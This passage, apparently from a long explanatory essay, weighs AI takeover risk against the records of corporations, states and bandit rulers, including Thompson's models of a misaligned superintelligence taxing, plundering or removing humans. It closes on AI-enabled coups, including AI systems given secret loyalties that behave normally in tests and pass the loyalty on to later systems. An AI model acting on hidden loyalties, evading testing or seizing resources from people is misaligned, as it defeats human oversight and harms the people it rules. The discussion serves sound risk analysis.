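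The continuity view also includes a remedy, in which AI would be one more powerful system to balance against the others. *Popular Tropes* (2023), a post on the blog From Arse to Elbow, quotes the *Economist* article's claim that "we eke out freedom by setting one against another". Bureaucracies restrain markets, voters restrain bureaucrats, and both markets and bureaucracies restrain majorities. This approach works only if no system is strong enough to ignore the others, and the novelty view disputes that this would hold for AI.

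### Why companies have not destroyed the world

The standard argument for existential risk from AI is roughly that AI systems more capable than humans will probably pursue goals, and those goals will probably not match human ones, because nobody knows how to write down what humans value or how to give a system a written goal exactly. Since the systems will also be much more capable than people, the future will probably go very badly. Grace replaces "AI system" with "corporation" and finds that the argument works about as well. Companies pursue goals because doing so is profitable. Revenue is a useful goal for a while but becomes harmful if a company pursues it far enough, and nobody knows how to give a company a precise goal and be sure the company will keep it. A large company is also far more capable than any individual, yet few people expect companies to wipe out humanity.

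Grace concludes that the argument "proves too much", because if superhuman capability and imperfect goals were enough for catastrophe, companies should have caused one. She anticipates the reply that companies are different because they consist of humans, or are not clever or coherent enough. Any of these might be true, she says, but then the argument about AI has to include them. People who fear AI have to say which further property makes it dangerous and show that AI systems will have it.

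The record of companies is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. The modern corporation is only two or three centuries old, and Runciman thinks that if nuclear war or the exhaustion of natural resources ends the world, states and corporations will have caused it. The record is also subject to a selection effect, because nobody would be around to observe that companies had destroyed humanity. Smaller disasters leave survivors to record them, so their number and size are a better guide to the risk.

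Companies may also be the wrong organisations to look at, because states are more powerful. According to a review excerpted in Slashdot's *Maybe We Already Have Runaway Machines*, Runciman compares the state to a general AI, which serves many purposes, and the corporation to a narrow AI, which does the limited range of tasks the state leaves to it. Governments tax companies, break them up and forbid them to own nuclear weapons. Companies might therefore have behaved well only because a stronger power was watching them. Some companies without such oversight behaved like conquerors. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company ruled much of India with an army of about 200,000 men, and it lost its territories only when the British government took them over in 1858.

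Governments have a much worse record. Several have built nuclear arsenals that could kill a large part of humanity, and have come close to using them, most famously over Cuba in 1962. Governments can also kill millions without meaning to. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives the example of Maoist China, where provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, so the central authorities took grain that was not surplus, and more than 30 million people starved. The Chinese state was a capable agent with a false picture of the world and a goal that overrode everything else, which is close to what people fear from misaligned AI.

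But no government has ruled everyone, and none has lasted forever. Rival states, and the need to keep human staff and soldiers loyal, have so far limited the damage. On this evidence, superhuman agents with bad goals or bad information can kill tens of millions while the rest of the world survives and sometimes learns from it. That is much less than extinction, but it does not support the relaxed conclusion that people sometimes draw from Grace's comparison. Anyone who argues for AI risk still has to answer her challenge by explaining why the limits that worked on governments would fail on AI.

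### What large numbers can and cannot do

*Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, distinguishes three ways in which something could be far more intelligent than a person. A speed superintelligence thinks as a human does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is qualitatively smarter than humans, as humans are than chimpanzees. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, argues that corporations are superintelligent only in a limited sense. They come closest to collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserves that term for groups much more capable than any company so far.

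Institutions work best on jobs that people can divide, and at these jobs they are plainly more capable than any individual. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses airliners as an example. Boeing's best aircraft is far better than anything one of its engineers could design alone, because thousands of people can each work on a part, such as a wing joint or a fuel pump, and then fit the results together.

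Adding people helps less on tasks that do not divide so well. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to win at the board game Go in 2010, before AI could help. The company could let its strongest player choose the moves, but it would not play much better than that person. In 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the top-rated chess player, played one game online against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. They voted on each move, with a day to decide, advice from four talented young players, and message boards for comparing analysis. Kasparov won after 62 moves. He said afterwards that he had never put so much effort into a game, so the team played far better than its average member would have, but 50,000 people were still not enough to beat him. A single game proves little, and a vote is not the best way to combine opinions.

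Bostrom's quality form of superintelligence is harder for organizations to reach. AISafety.info claims that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. This can't be tested, but Grace gives a reason why something like it could be true. Suppose mathematical problems could be graded by difficulty, and the best living mathematicians could solve problems at level 9 but not at level 10. If extra people did not help, humanity as a whole could not solve a level 10 problem either. An AI that could solve one would be only slightly better than the best human, but on that problem it would be better than the entire species. This is an important exception to Grace's broader argument that one clever system cannot outdo a society. How often it applies depends on how much of science and strategy consists of problems that a single mind has to solve in full.

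Numbers do not produce speed either. If a fraction *s* of a project has to happen in sequence, and the rest divides perfectly among *n* workers, then the project goes

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*)

times as fast as it would with one worker. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. When a tenth of the work has to happen in sequence, a thousand workers are about 9.9 times as fast as one, and no number of workers can reach ten. A project that would take one person 1,000 days will therefore take any company at least 100. But a thousand workers who each thought ten times faster would need only about ten days, because their speed also shortens the part that nobody can divide. The formula leaves out the time people lose in meetings, which makes it generous to large companies. It is too generous to fast thinkers if part of the sequence is waiting for concrete to set.

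### Copying, coordination and surprise

Even sympathisers with the continuity view notice that AI differs from corporations and states. The economist DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, describes AI systems as shoggoths that are no longer slow, "but fast, adaptive, and—potentially—autonomous". Arbital's comparison covers several more properties.

Companies can copy their rules, logos and software, but not their people. To open a new branch, a coffee chain has to hire and train new staff, who may not be as good as its existing staff. The owner of an AI system can copy all of the system's skills at once, for the price of the chips and electricity that each copy needs.

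Employees of a company coordinate less well than copies of an AI system might, because they misunderstand one another and have interests of their own. Arbital points out that if a company had a rival's chief executive murdered, the company might profit, but the people who arranged it would risk prison. Many managers also hold back from what would be best for the company because they are afraid, lazy or loyal to something else. This makes companies both less effective and less dangerous. In a group of perfectly coordinated AI copies, the members' interests would not differ from those of the group.

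An institution can reorganise itself and buy better tools, but most of its thinking happens in human brains, which it cannot redesign. According to Arbital, companies make little use even of the improvements available to them. Very few run internal prediction markets, in which staff bet on questions such as whether a product will ship on time, perhaps because the results tend to embarrass overconfident managers. An AI system that could rewrite its own algorithms might improve much faster, and a small lead could then grow quickly. If one project were two months ahead of another and its system began to think a hundred times faster than people, that system would do the equivalent of nearly 17 years of human thinking before the second project reached the same point.

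Competitors, journalists and investors can often predict a company's moves by putting themselves in the place of its managers, who think like other people. They can also often see a better plan than the one the company is following, and its share price may fall when it announces a stupid decision. The asymmetry between a person and a company is therefore usually limited, at least if the person can draw on the judgement of others. A superintelligence might be harder to predict. Someone who plays chess against a much better opponent may be sure of losing without being able to guess the opponent's next move. The real world has no fixed list of legal moves, so a superintelligence's winning move might be something that no human had thought of.

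| Property | Company or state | Hypothetical superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Far better than any person | Far better, without having to recruit |
| Serial work | About as good as its best member | Could be much better than any human |
| Speed of thought | No faster than its staff | Could think much faster than people can react |
| Copying | Copies its procedures but has to train people | Copies all of its skills at once |
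| Coordination | Staff misunderstand one another and have their own interests | Copies might share a single goal |
| Self-improvement | Can reorganise but cannot redesign its staff | Might redesign its own algorithms |
| Predictability | Outsiders can often guess its moves | Might do things nobody has imagined |

The right-hand column lists possibilities, which Arbital largely assumes. It compares companies with a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible and has every advantage a designer could want, so anything would look tame beside it. Arbital is right that calling corporations "superintelligences" does not make superintelligence safe, but listing what an imaginary agent could do does not show that anyone is about to build one. It is more useful to compare companies with the AI systems that exist.

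### Which differences already exist

AI systems in 2026 have real advantages in speed and copying. In the persuasion experiments, AI beat elite debaters by writing more, and faster. An owner with enough hardware can start thousands of copies in an afternoon, which no employer could do with staff. Both advantages shrink when the work has to wait for something other than thought. *Understanding AI as a social technology*, an essay in Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter, describes how the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that such bottlenecks will slow AI down at every stage. Their example is air traffic control, parts of which still run on mid-twentieth-century technology because reorganising around a new tool is so hard. The bottlenecks protect people mainly where AI needs permission or physical equipment to act, and much less in finance, software or political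 advertising, where a fast system can finish before anyone has checked what it is doing.

AI self-improvement exists in a partial form. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic goes beyond anything a company could do to its employees' brains. But human researchers are still in control, so the present process looks more like a company with excellent tools than like the runaway improvement Arbital describes.

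The differences in serial work and predictability apply mostly to the hypothetical system. Chess engines have been better than any human at one serial task for years, but the newest general models are still uneven. People do find these models hard to predict, but often because the models fail in odd ways and do worse than expected, which is the opposite of the reason Arbital gives. People can usually recognize such failures afterwards. An agent whose surprising moves turn out to be good is much harder to cope with, because people who overrule it will usually regret it and will eventually stop doing so.

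Grace adds that AI systems should be compared with people who have AI too. A company that uses the latest models gains some of their speed and can copy them. If a team of humans with AI tools can do everything an AI agent can, the agent's advantage might stay small, at least for large and important tasks where a little delay does not matter. She thinks agents might keep a clear lead in situations that change quickly, such as a negotiation or a cyberattack. Her argument is somewhat reassuring about AI taking over from institutions, but less so for individual citizens, who would face institutions that had lost some of the slowness and clumsiness that used to protect citizens.

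### A firm or one mind

The right precedent also depends on how many copies of an AI system behave when they work together. Centuries of experience with firms are relevant if the copies behave like a firm, but much less of that experience is relevant if they behave like one enormous mind. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, expects something close to the single mind. A chief executive's orders now lose some of their meaning at each level of management, but he predicts that up to millions of agents will soon obey an executive's orders in unison.

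Farrell and Shalizi think this misunderstands what organisations do. Much of a bureaucracy's work is choosing between aims that nobody can measure on one scale. During the Depression, the American agency that ran public works had to choose between helping the unemployed at once and spending to revive the economy. Its leaders could not settle this with a single order, because the conflict recurred in smaller decisions at every level, and officials dealt with it by adjusting to one another. AI agents with the same instructions would face the same conflict, but they might not resolve it in the same way, since a language model's answers can vary greatly with the wording of a question. Farrell and Shalizi also cite research in which models tended to become "hot messes" as they went on reasoning, a problem that making models larger does not readily solve.

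The way developers build these systems is another reason to expect something like a firm. Copies of a model mostly cooperate by sending each other text, as employees do by email. The number of pairs who might need to talk rises from 45 in a group of 10 to 4,950 in a group of 100, whether the members are clerks or copies. Updating a large model is expensive, so developers do it only at long intervals. Between updates, copies learn of each other's discoveries only by writing them down and reading them. Arbital's superintelligence can instead work on a problem as one big brain, with all its parts in direct contact. Thousands of copies that exchange text have not become such a brain, just as the World did not become a better player than Kasparov.

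Copies of one AI model are more alike than the members of any human workforce, because they learned from the same data and have the same habits and blind spots. Suppose a reviewer misses one serious mistake in ten. Three human reviewers who err independently will all miss the same mistake only once in a thousand times, but three copies with exactly the same blind spot will all miss it once in ten. Real colleagues are not fully independent, and copies with different instructions are not fully identical, so the true figures lie in between. Likewise, a company that plans a crime runs the risk that an employee will object, whereas copies of one model may all object or all go along. Incidents in 2026 have also shown that agents can coordinate without being told to.

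Many copies of one AI model working together would be most like a firm staffed entirely by copies of one person. Such a firm would not be much smarter than that person, but it would be fast and hard-working, and it would lack the internal disagreement that often stops ordinary firms from doing something terrible or foolish. Developers could restore some of that disagreement. Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of different models that debate one another, as people with different outlooks do. The models would have to be different enough to notice each other's mistakes, which is less likely if they all come from one developer or were trained on much the same text.

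## Why the strong have often spared the weak

A medieval king with a loyal army could have seized all the grain and cattle in his kingdom in a single autumn. Kings seldom did, and in most years their subjects kept enough to eat and to sow the next crop. Kindness can't be the whole explanation, since the same kings often let their soldiers plunder foreign villages. Economists who study government have therefore looked for reasons a strong party might leave something to a weak one it doesn't care about. If such reasons exist, they might also restrain an AI system that doesn't care about people.

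### Punishment and exit

Sometimes the weak can punish the strong. A threat of punishment works only if the victim would carry it out, and that depends on the cost. Suppose a thief takes a bicycle worth $100, and the owner could get it back by spending $50 on a lawyer. The owner will probably do so, and a thief who expects this is better off buying a bicycle. If the lawyer costs $500, the owner probably won't hire one, and the thief can expect to keep the bicycle. Economists call a threat credible if carrying it out would be in the interest of whoever made it. Courts and police make many threats credible by spreading the cost over all taxpayers, but they offer little protection against a ruler who commands them.

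People who cannot punish a ruler may still be able to leave him, and a ruler who expects this has a reason to take less. Medieval merchants could avoid a town whose lord robbed them, and he then lost the tolls they would have paid. The economist Mancur Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, observed that capital often flees from dictatorships to stable democracies, even though it earns only modest returns there.

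The option to leave protects people only if they have somewhere to go and can take their wealth with them. It can protect a merchant who sends his silver abroad, but not a farmer, who can't move his field. Rulers can also close the border, as East Germany did in Berlin in 1961 after millions of its citizens had left.

### Roving and stationary bandits

Olson was mainly interested in rulers whose subjects had neither remedy. He found his answer while reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country, taxed people heavily and pocketed much of the money. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large band led by a robber called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he robbed them continually, whereas the bandits soon moved on.

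Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because the next bandit would take it. Villagers who expect to lose everything stop producing, and soon there is little left to steal. A stationary bandit, who stays in one place and keeps other thieves out, wants to rob the same people again next year, so he gets more in the long run by taking only part of what they produce and leaving them a reason to work. He also has a reason to stop them from killing or maiming one another. Olson called a ruler's stake in his subjects' future output an encompassing interest. If a ruler collects a third of any increase in his subjects' income, he gains by spending a dollar on roads or policing whenever it raises their income by more than three dollars.

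The same self-interest leads the ruler to choose the tax rate that brings him the most revenue. Suppose people would produce 100 units if they paid no tax, and one unit less for every percentage point of tax. At a rate of 90% they produce 10 units and the ruler collects 9. At 50% they produce 50 and he collects 25, which is the most he can get. He has no reason to move from 50%, even though his subjects would be much better off with a lower rate. Olson compared such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf. Ranchers also send cattle to slaughter, so the comparison is less comforting than he seems to have intended.

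An encompassing interest protects people only as long as the ruler cares about the future. A king who thinks he may lose his throne within a year gains by seizing any property worth more than the tax he could collect on it in that year. He then acts like a roving bandit. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely shout "long live the king". A king could promise to respect property, but no court could hold him to it. On Olson's account, secure rights arose where no leader was strong enough to rule alone, as in England after its civil wars.

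Some real dictators do not fit the theory. The economist Tyler Cowen objected in Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) that much of Olson's argument treats the stationary bandit as something like a profit-maximiser, and he named Stalin and Mao as rulers who were not. Mao's government had a large stake in the Chinese harvest and still caused a famine. A stake in what people produce restrains a ruler only if he wants the revenue more than he wants other things, and knows which policies would destroy it. Olson's assumption may suit some imagined AI systems better than it suited Mao, because a system like the paperclip maximiser pursues a single goal, as the idealised agents in economic models often do.

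### Trading with bandits on credit

Feng's subjects benefited because he stayed. Peter Leeson's *Trading with Bandits* (2007) studies mobile robbers whose victims could not move. In the second half of the nineteenth century, caravans travelled between the coast of Angola and villages deep in the interior to collect ivory, beeswax and wild rubber. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people. It was usually better armed than the villagers, who could get guns only from caravans, and it could leave before anyone organised a pursuit. A village gained nothing by refusing to trade with a caravan that had robbed it, because the caravan could come back and rob it again.

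Much peaceful trade still took place. By the end of the century, producers in the interior supplied exports worth nearly $4 million a year through Angola alone. Leeson argues that this was because villagers kept very little worth stealing. They left the rubber in the forest and the ivory on the elephants until someone had paid for them. Caravans therefore found almost nothing to plunder, but they could pay in advance with cloth, alcohol and tobacco and collect the goods months or years later. Villagers soon used up these payments, so caravans could not take them back. Once a caravan had paid, it had a reason to keep its debtors alive and protect them from other caravans.

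The method failed when caravans wanted slaves. Villagers could leave rubber in the forest, but a caravan could seize the villagers themselves. Reports from the first half of the century rarely mention credit. Credit became common only from the 1840s and 1850s, after Angola had prohibited slave trading and ivory, rubber and wax had grown more important. Leeson takes this timing as support for his account. It is suggestive, but buyers might have paid in advance anyway, because someone had to feed the hunters during a long hunt. His evidence also comes mostly from about 20 European travellers, who had fewer chances to describe villages that caravans had destroyed.

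Credit did not make the two sides equal. Impatient caravans still plundered villages that kept much of their wealth in livestock or slaves, and these villages charged other traders tribute to cover the losses. Leeson also expects that a caravan without competitors could have left villagers barely better off than they would have been without trade. Villagers could do well where caravans competed. One traveller complained that people who already had plenty of cloth asked higher prices than he could afford.

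### A superintelligence that collects taxes

Henry Thompson, an economist at the University of Mississippi, applies these ideas to AI in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026). He accepts much of what people who fear AI assume. His superintelligence is misaligned, gives no weight to human welfare and always wants more resources. It needs zinc to make paperclips, and it can either buy the zinc from the humans who own it or steal it. Thompson then removes people's protections one at a time.

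At first, a human government can punish the AI by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The AI will buy the zinc rather than steal it if it expects punishment, and it will expect punishment if the theft would hurt people more than punishing the AI would. People might put up with small thefts, as shops put up with some shoplifting, because stopping all of them would cost too much.

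Next, the AI becomes too strong for any government to punish, but it has equally strong rivals, each with its own territory. If it steals everything, people move some of their zinc production to a rival that takes less. Thompson calls this a "market for theft", and it resembles how towns with lower taxes or better schools attract residents. An AI that cares enough about future zinc will therefore take only part of what people produce. The argument works only if people can move their mines and factories, or at least build new ones elsewhere, without the AI being able to stop them. Thompson concedes that people would have no exit if the AI systems colluded, or if one became far stronger than the rest.

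He then supposes that a single AI rules and nobody can leave. People no longer have a decision to make, so the outcome depends on whether the AI prefers plunder or a steady tax. Let *S* be what it gets in the period it plunders, *s* what it gets in each period after plundering, when people have little reason to produce, and *T* what it gets in every period if it taxes instead. Its patience, *d*, is the present value of one unit received a period later, and lies between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.9, a tonne of zinc next period is worth as much to the AI as 0.9 tonnes now.

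Taxing forever is worth *T* + *dT* + *d*²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − *d*). Plundering is worth *S* now plus a stream of *s* from the next period onwards. The AI therefore taxes if

*T*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*)

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition:

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is the AI's immediate gain from plundering instead of taxing. The left-hand side is the present value of the drop in its takings one period later.

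Thompson gives no numbers, so these are invented. Suppose plunder yields 100 now and 10 in each later period, while the tax yields 40 in every period. The AI does at least as well by taxing if its discount factor, *d*, is at least about 0.67. If *d* is 0.9, taxing is worth 400 in total and plundering 190, so the AI taxes. If *d* is 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110, so it plunders.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. But patience also depends on how secure the AI feels. Olson's kings plundered when they feared losing the throne, and an AI that expected its developers to replace it within months would be in a similar position. It might also gain more from having zinc now than from having it next year. If it could turn one tonne into one and a half tonnes over one period, a tonne received at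 the end of that period would be worth only 0.67 tonnes now, which is the borderline in the example. An AI whose resources grew by more than 50% per period would therefore plunder, even if it cared about the distant future as much as about the present.

Some safety researchers have proposed giving AI systems short-term goals so they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this could backfire, because a powerful AI with a short horizon would behave like a roving bandit. His warning applies to systems already strong enough to plunder, but a system with short-term goals, like the share adviser in Bales's argument, might never try to become that strong. A long horizon could give an AI a reason to spare the people it ruled, but also a reason to seek power over them in the first place.

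Thompson's bleakest case is an AI that will get only one chance to take anything from people, perhaps because many other systems want the same zinc. It has no encompassing interest, so people have to do what Leeson's villagers did and produce only what they need to live. The AI can then ignore them or pay in advance for zinc they have yet to mine. If, to use invented numbers again, the zinc is worth 50 to it on delivery and ignoring people is worth 30, it will pay in advance as long as *d* is at least 30/50, or 0.6. If it is less patient, it will leave people alone, and they will stay poor. The villagers' problem with slave traders has a counterpart here, because people who refuse to mine zinc still cannot withhold the land under their houses.

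Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot credibly punish the AI, they have no exit, and the AI is myopic. If any of these conditions is missing, he expects people to do better, though they might still do badly. He argues that a patient AI that enslaved people would give them food, healthcare and education if this increased what it could extract from them. Even a moderate tax, the milder outcome, would leave people under complete domination in the republican sense, because the AI could raise the tax whenever its calculations changed and nobody could stop it.

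### When removing people pays better

Thompson assumes that an AI that plunders people will be poorer in later periods than one that taxes them. This is reasonable if human work is the only thing the AI wants from people. But people also use land, energy, water and metals. An AI that got rid of people would lose their work but gain the resources they had been using.

Suppose, in another invented example, that removing humans frees resources worth 50 to the AI in every period. Then *s* is 50 instead of 10, while *S* is still 100 and *T* is still 40. For people to be protected, *d* × 50 must be at least 60, so *d* must be at least 1.2. This is impossible because *d* is always below 1, so people are no longer protected, however patient the AI is. Between these two values of *s*, the protection weakens as the freed resources become more valuable.

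| Yield per period after plunder (*s*) | Patience needed for the AI to prefer taxing (*d*) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 1.00, which is just out of reach |
| 50 | 1.20, which is impossible |

In the last case, a patient AI has more reason to remove people than a myopic one. Removing people gives the AI 100 instead of 40 in the first period and 50 instead of 40 in every later period, so it gains more the more it values later periods. Removing people is worth 70 more to the AI than taxing them when *d* is 0.5, and 150 more when *d* is 0.9. People who can neither punish the AI nor leave therefore face the worst outcome even if the AI is patient.

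Olson noted that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to keep slaves or subjugate other tribes, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to support a guard. A band that defeated its neighbours might still have wanted their hunting grounds. Rulers gained what Olson called an encompassing interest, a stake in their subjects' prosperity, when farming let ordinary people produce a surplus worth taxing. That interest could end if machines made the surplus worthless, which might happen under human rulers too if AI took over the work of their soldiers and officials.

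An AI would probably not start out in this position. It would at first need people to run power stations, mine metals and build chips, and Olson's reasoning would apply for as long as it needed them. People might mistake this dependence for goodwill, because an AI that spared them for their labour would behave much like one that wished them well.

Thompson cites a 2018 paper by the economist Joshua Gans, who suggested that a paperclip maximiser might not try to seize everything because it would have to delegate the work to other AI systems that it could not control. Thompson leaves this aside because the superintelligence he imagines is strong enough to control its helpers. For an AI that is self-sufficient and harms people only as a side effect, he proposes a bribe. If it pollutes the air, people could pay it to stop, and the greater the harm, the more they would be willing to pay. But they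 would also need to own something that the AI wanted and could not simply take, and have some way to make it keep its side of the bargain.

### Comparative advantage

Thompson answers the objection that a superintelligence would not need human labour. He argues that even if it could make zinc better than people can, its computing power might be worth more in other work, such as designing nanomachines. It would then do better to leave the zinc to people, who have fewer valuable things to do with their time. Economists call this comparative advantage. His paper seems to have drawn no detailed published reply. Cowen welcomed it in Marginal Revolution's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025) as a contribution to a subject with few formal models, and added that no single paper should be the final word. But other writers have argued at length about comparative advantage and AI.

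The economics writer Noah Smith makes the best-known case for optimism in Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. In his example, an AI using a given amount of computing power could produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor could produce $200 in the same appointment. The AI is five times as good a doctor as the human, but using it as one would gain $1,000 and give up $2,000, so it makes sense to use the AI for engineering and hire the human doctor. Smith thinks that as long as computing power is limited, this would hold even if AI became cheaper, because a richer society would find ever more valuable things for its AI to do.

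This explains why people might still have work, but it doesn't guarantee that they could live on the pay. In Smith's example, the human doctor produces $200 of value and so can earn at most $200 for the appointment. If AI companies bid up the price of land and energy until her food and housing for the same time cost $300, she would still gain by working, since $200 is better than nothing. She would also starve. Matthew Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, makes this objection with the help of a standard model in which an economy's output is

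*Y* = *A* × *L*^*a* × *K*^*b*

Here *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as machines and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to at most 1. In a competitive market, a worker earns what one additional worker would add to output, which is *a* × *A* × *L*^(*a* − 1) × *K*^*b*. Because *a* is less than 1, this wage falls as *L* grows. If AI systems can do everything human workers do, each new system adds to *L*. If *a* is 0.6, ten times as much labour would cut wages to about 40% of their previous level if nothing else changed.

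Barnett thinks wages could still rise for many years, because AI would also build more machines and improve technology. He is more pessimistic about the long run, because investment cannot create more land and technology cannot improve forever. Even growth of 1% a year would multiply productivity by about 10^129 over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In an economy of humans, wages can't stay below subsistence for long, because workers die and the survivors become scarcer and better paid. AI workers that needed less energy than a human body would remove this floor. Barnett guesses that the chance of human wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

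He adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare payments or charity. This is an important reassurance if humans own the AI systems or can tax their owners, but under Thompson's superintelligence humans could do neither.

Comparative advantage also assumes that the weaker side is free to refuse to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with the economist David Ricardo's original example. Without trade, England needs 220 hours of work to produce one unit each of cloth and wine, and Portugal needs only 170. Both countries are still better off specialising and trading than not trading at all. If England conquered Portugal, England's dictator would still want the Portuguese to do the work they were relatively best at. But whether they benefited would depend entirely on him, and he might want their vineyards more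 than their labour.

Horses never had the option of refusing. One reader commenting on the same post says the American horse population fell from a peak of about 20 million in 1912 to a low of 4.5 million in 1959. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after the car arrived, but their owners had better uses for the stables and the time spent on their care. Another reader asks what price would make it worth accepting a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler may have nothing better to do, but the supervision and wasted food could easily outweigh the value of the help, and human help might be worth as little to a superintelligence.

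The case against human labour also assumes that AI could replace people completely and at lower cost. In a discussion of the post *AGI will not make labor worthless*, one commenter argues that in that case it would make sense to get rid of the humans and use their food and energy to run more AI. Another replies that perfect replacement is "a very big if", because being better than humans at a narrowly defined job is not enough. People may want a human priest or chess opponent even if a machine does the job better. Such preferences would help people earn a living from one another, but Thompson's superintelligence has no reason to share them.

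Smith largely accepts the point about resources. He writes that only AI needs computing power, but people and AI both need energy, and AI's owners could bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. As precedents he mentions cash crops in India, which scholars think worsened a famine that killed millions there in the late nineteenth century, and the farm businesses that use most of the Colorado River's water. In an introduction to a recent republication of his essay, he calls for laws to keep data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people need. Such laws could work while governments can punish whoever breaks them, but in Thompson's harder cases governments have lost that ability.

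## What changes when rulers no longer need other people

Rulers have needed their subjects to enforce orders as well as to pay taxes. No king can guard a prison or break up a riot alone, so even one who cares nothing for his subjects' prosperity has to keep some of them willing to carry out his orders. AI could remove this need while humans remain in charge. The resulting danger doesn't depend on misaligned AI, and might be greatest if AI systems obeyed every instruction.

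### How one person rules millions

Around 1550 the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked why a whole nation obeys a tyrant who has only two eyes and two hands, like anyone else. He answered in the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that people lend the tyrant their own eyes and hands. Five or six men profit from being close to him, six hundred profit from serving those few, and six thousand profit from serving the six hundred. La Boétie concluded that nobody would have to fight the tyrant, because he would fall if people stopped supporting him.

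In "Of the First Principles of Government" (1741), Hume argued that the governed are always stronger than their governors, so governments rest on opinion, meaning people's beliefs about whether obedience is right or in their interest. A Roman emperor might drive unarmed subjects about like animals, but he had to lead his guards "like men, by their opinion". Even a despot therefore needs the consent of at least a few people.

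*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three other political scientists, analyzes how the number of people a ruler has to satisfy affects the way he governs. It calls everyone with some say in choosing the ruler the selectorate, and the part of it whose support keeps him in office the winning coalition. A ruler with $1 billion to spend and a coalition of 1,000 can give each member $1 million. With a coalition of ten million he could give each only $100, so he does better to spend the money on roads and schools that they can all use. The theory therefore predicts that governments with large coalitions will treat their people better.

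It also matters how easily the ruler can replace his supporters. Let *R* be his budget, *W* the size of the coalition and *S* the size of the selectorate. A supporter who helps a rival into power might receive *R*/*W*, but only if the rival then keeps him in the new coalition, and the chance of that is about *W*/*S*. Switching sides is therefore worth

(*W*/*S*) × (*R*/*W*) = *R*/*S*

to him. In this much simplified version of the theory, a ruler who pays each supporter slightly more than that is safe, and keeps about *R* × (1 − *W*/*S*) for himself. If 1,000 supporters come from a ruling party of 10,000, they cost him $100,000 each and he keeps $900 million.

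Suppose a ruler with a budget of $1 billion replaces his soldiers with a robot army that needs ten technicians, and only 20 people in the country can do the job. Because the technicians are hard to replace, each can demand $50 million, which leaves the ruler with half his budget. On this reasoning, a ruler gains little from needing fewer people if he can't replace the ones he still needs. He becomes fully independent only when machines can do the technicians' work too.

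The theory's evidence is weaker than its logic. When Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone reanalysed the book's data in 2008, they found that many of the results disappeared once they controlled properly for how democratic each country was. But the basic claim that rulers depend on followers who might desert them doesn't rest on those statistics.

### Moscow, August 1991

The men who tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991 seemed to have all the followers they needed. The plotters included the vice-president, the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB security service. They confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea, and on 19 August they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, the elected president of Russia, the largest Soviet republic, went to the Russian parliament building, climbed onto a tank and called for a general strike.

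The plotters' orders then began to fail at one level after another. Major Sergei Evdokimov moved a handful of tanks over to the defenders' side. Journalists got footage of Yeltsin's speech into the state television news. Tens of thousands of people surrounded the parliament. The KGB's special unit, Alpha, was due to storm it on the second night, but its officers balked because they expected a massacre, and other commanders stalled. Three young men died that night in a clash with armoured vehicles, and in the morning the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city.

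The coup failed partly for reasons other than refusal. The plotters had missed an easy chance to arrest Yeltsin on the first morning, and they never seemed sure how much violence they were willing to use. Officers who later described their own defiance also knew by then which side had won. In Beijing two years earlier, Major General Xu Qinxian had refused to lead his troops against protesters. His superiors imprisoned him, other officers led the troops in, and the troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps many more. Still, a ruler can't be certain in advance how many people will refuse, and that uncertainty deters rulers from giving some orders that soldiers would have obeyed.

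### Soldiers

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar study how AI could remove this uncertainty. They worry that a small group could use AI to do what once took many willing accomplices. Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Hadshar, a researcher at the Forethought institute, has since widened the argument in *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup.

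The most open way to seize power with AI is through the chain of command. If developers train military systems to obey a head of state rather than the law, he can use them against parliament. A second way is to give a system a secret loyalty, so that it behaves normally in tests while serving a hidden person or group. Such systems could pass the loyalty on to the next generation they helped build, until some of them ended up in the army. A foreign government or executives of an AI company might do this. A third way is hacking, which could disable other people's systems or turn those systems against their owners.

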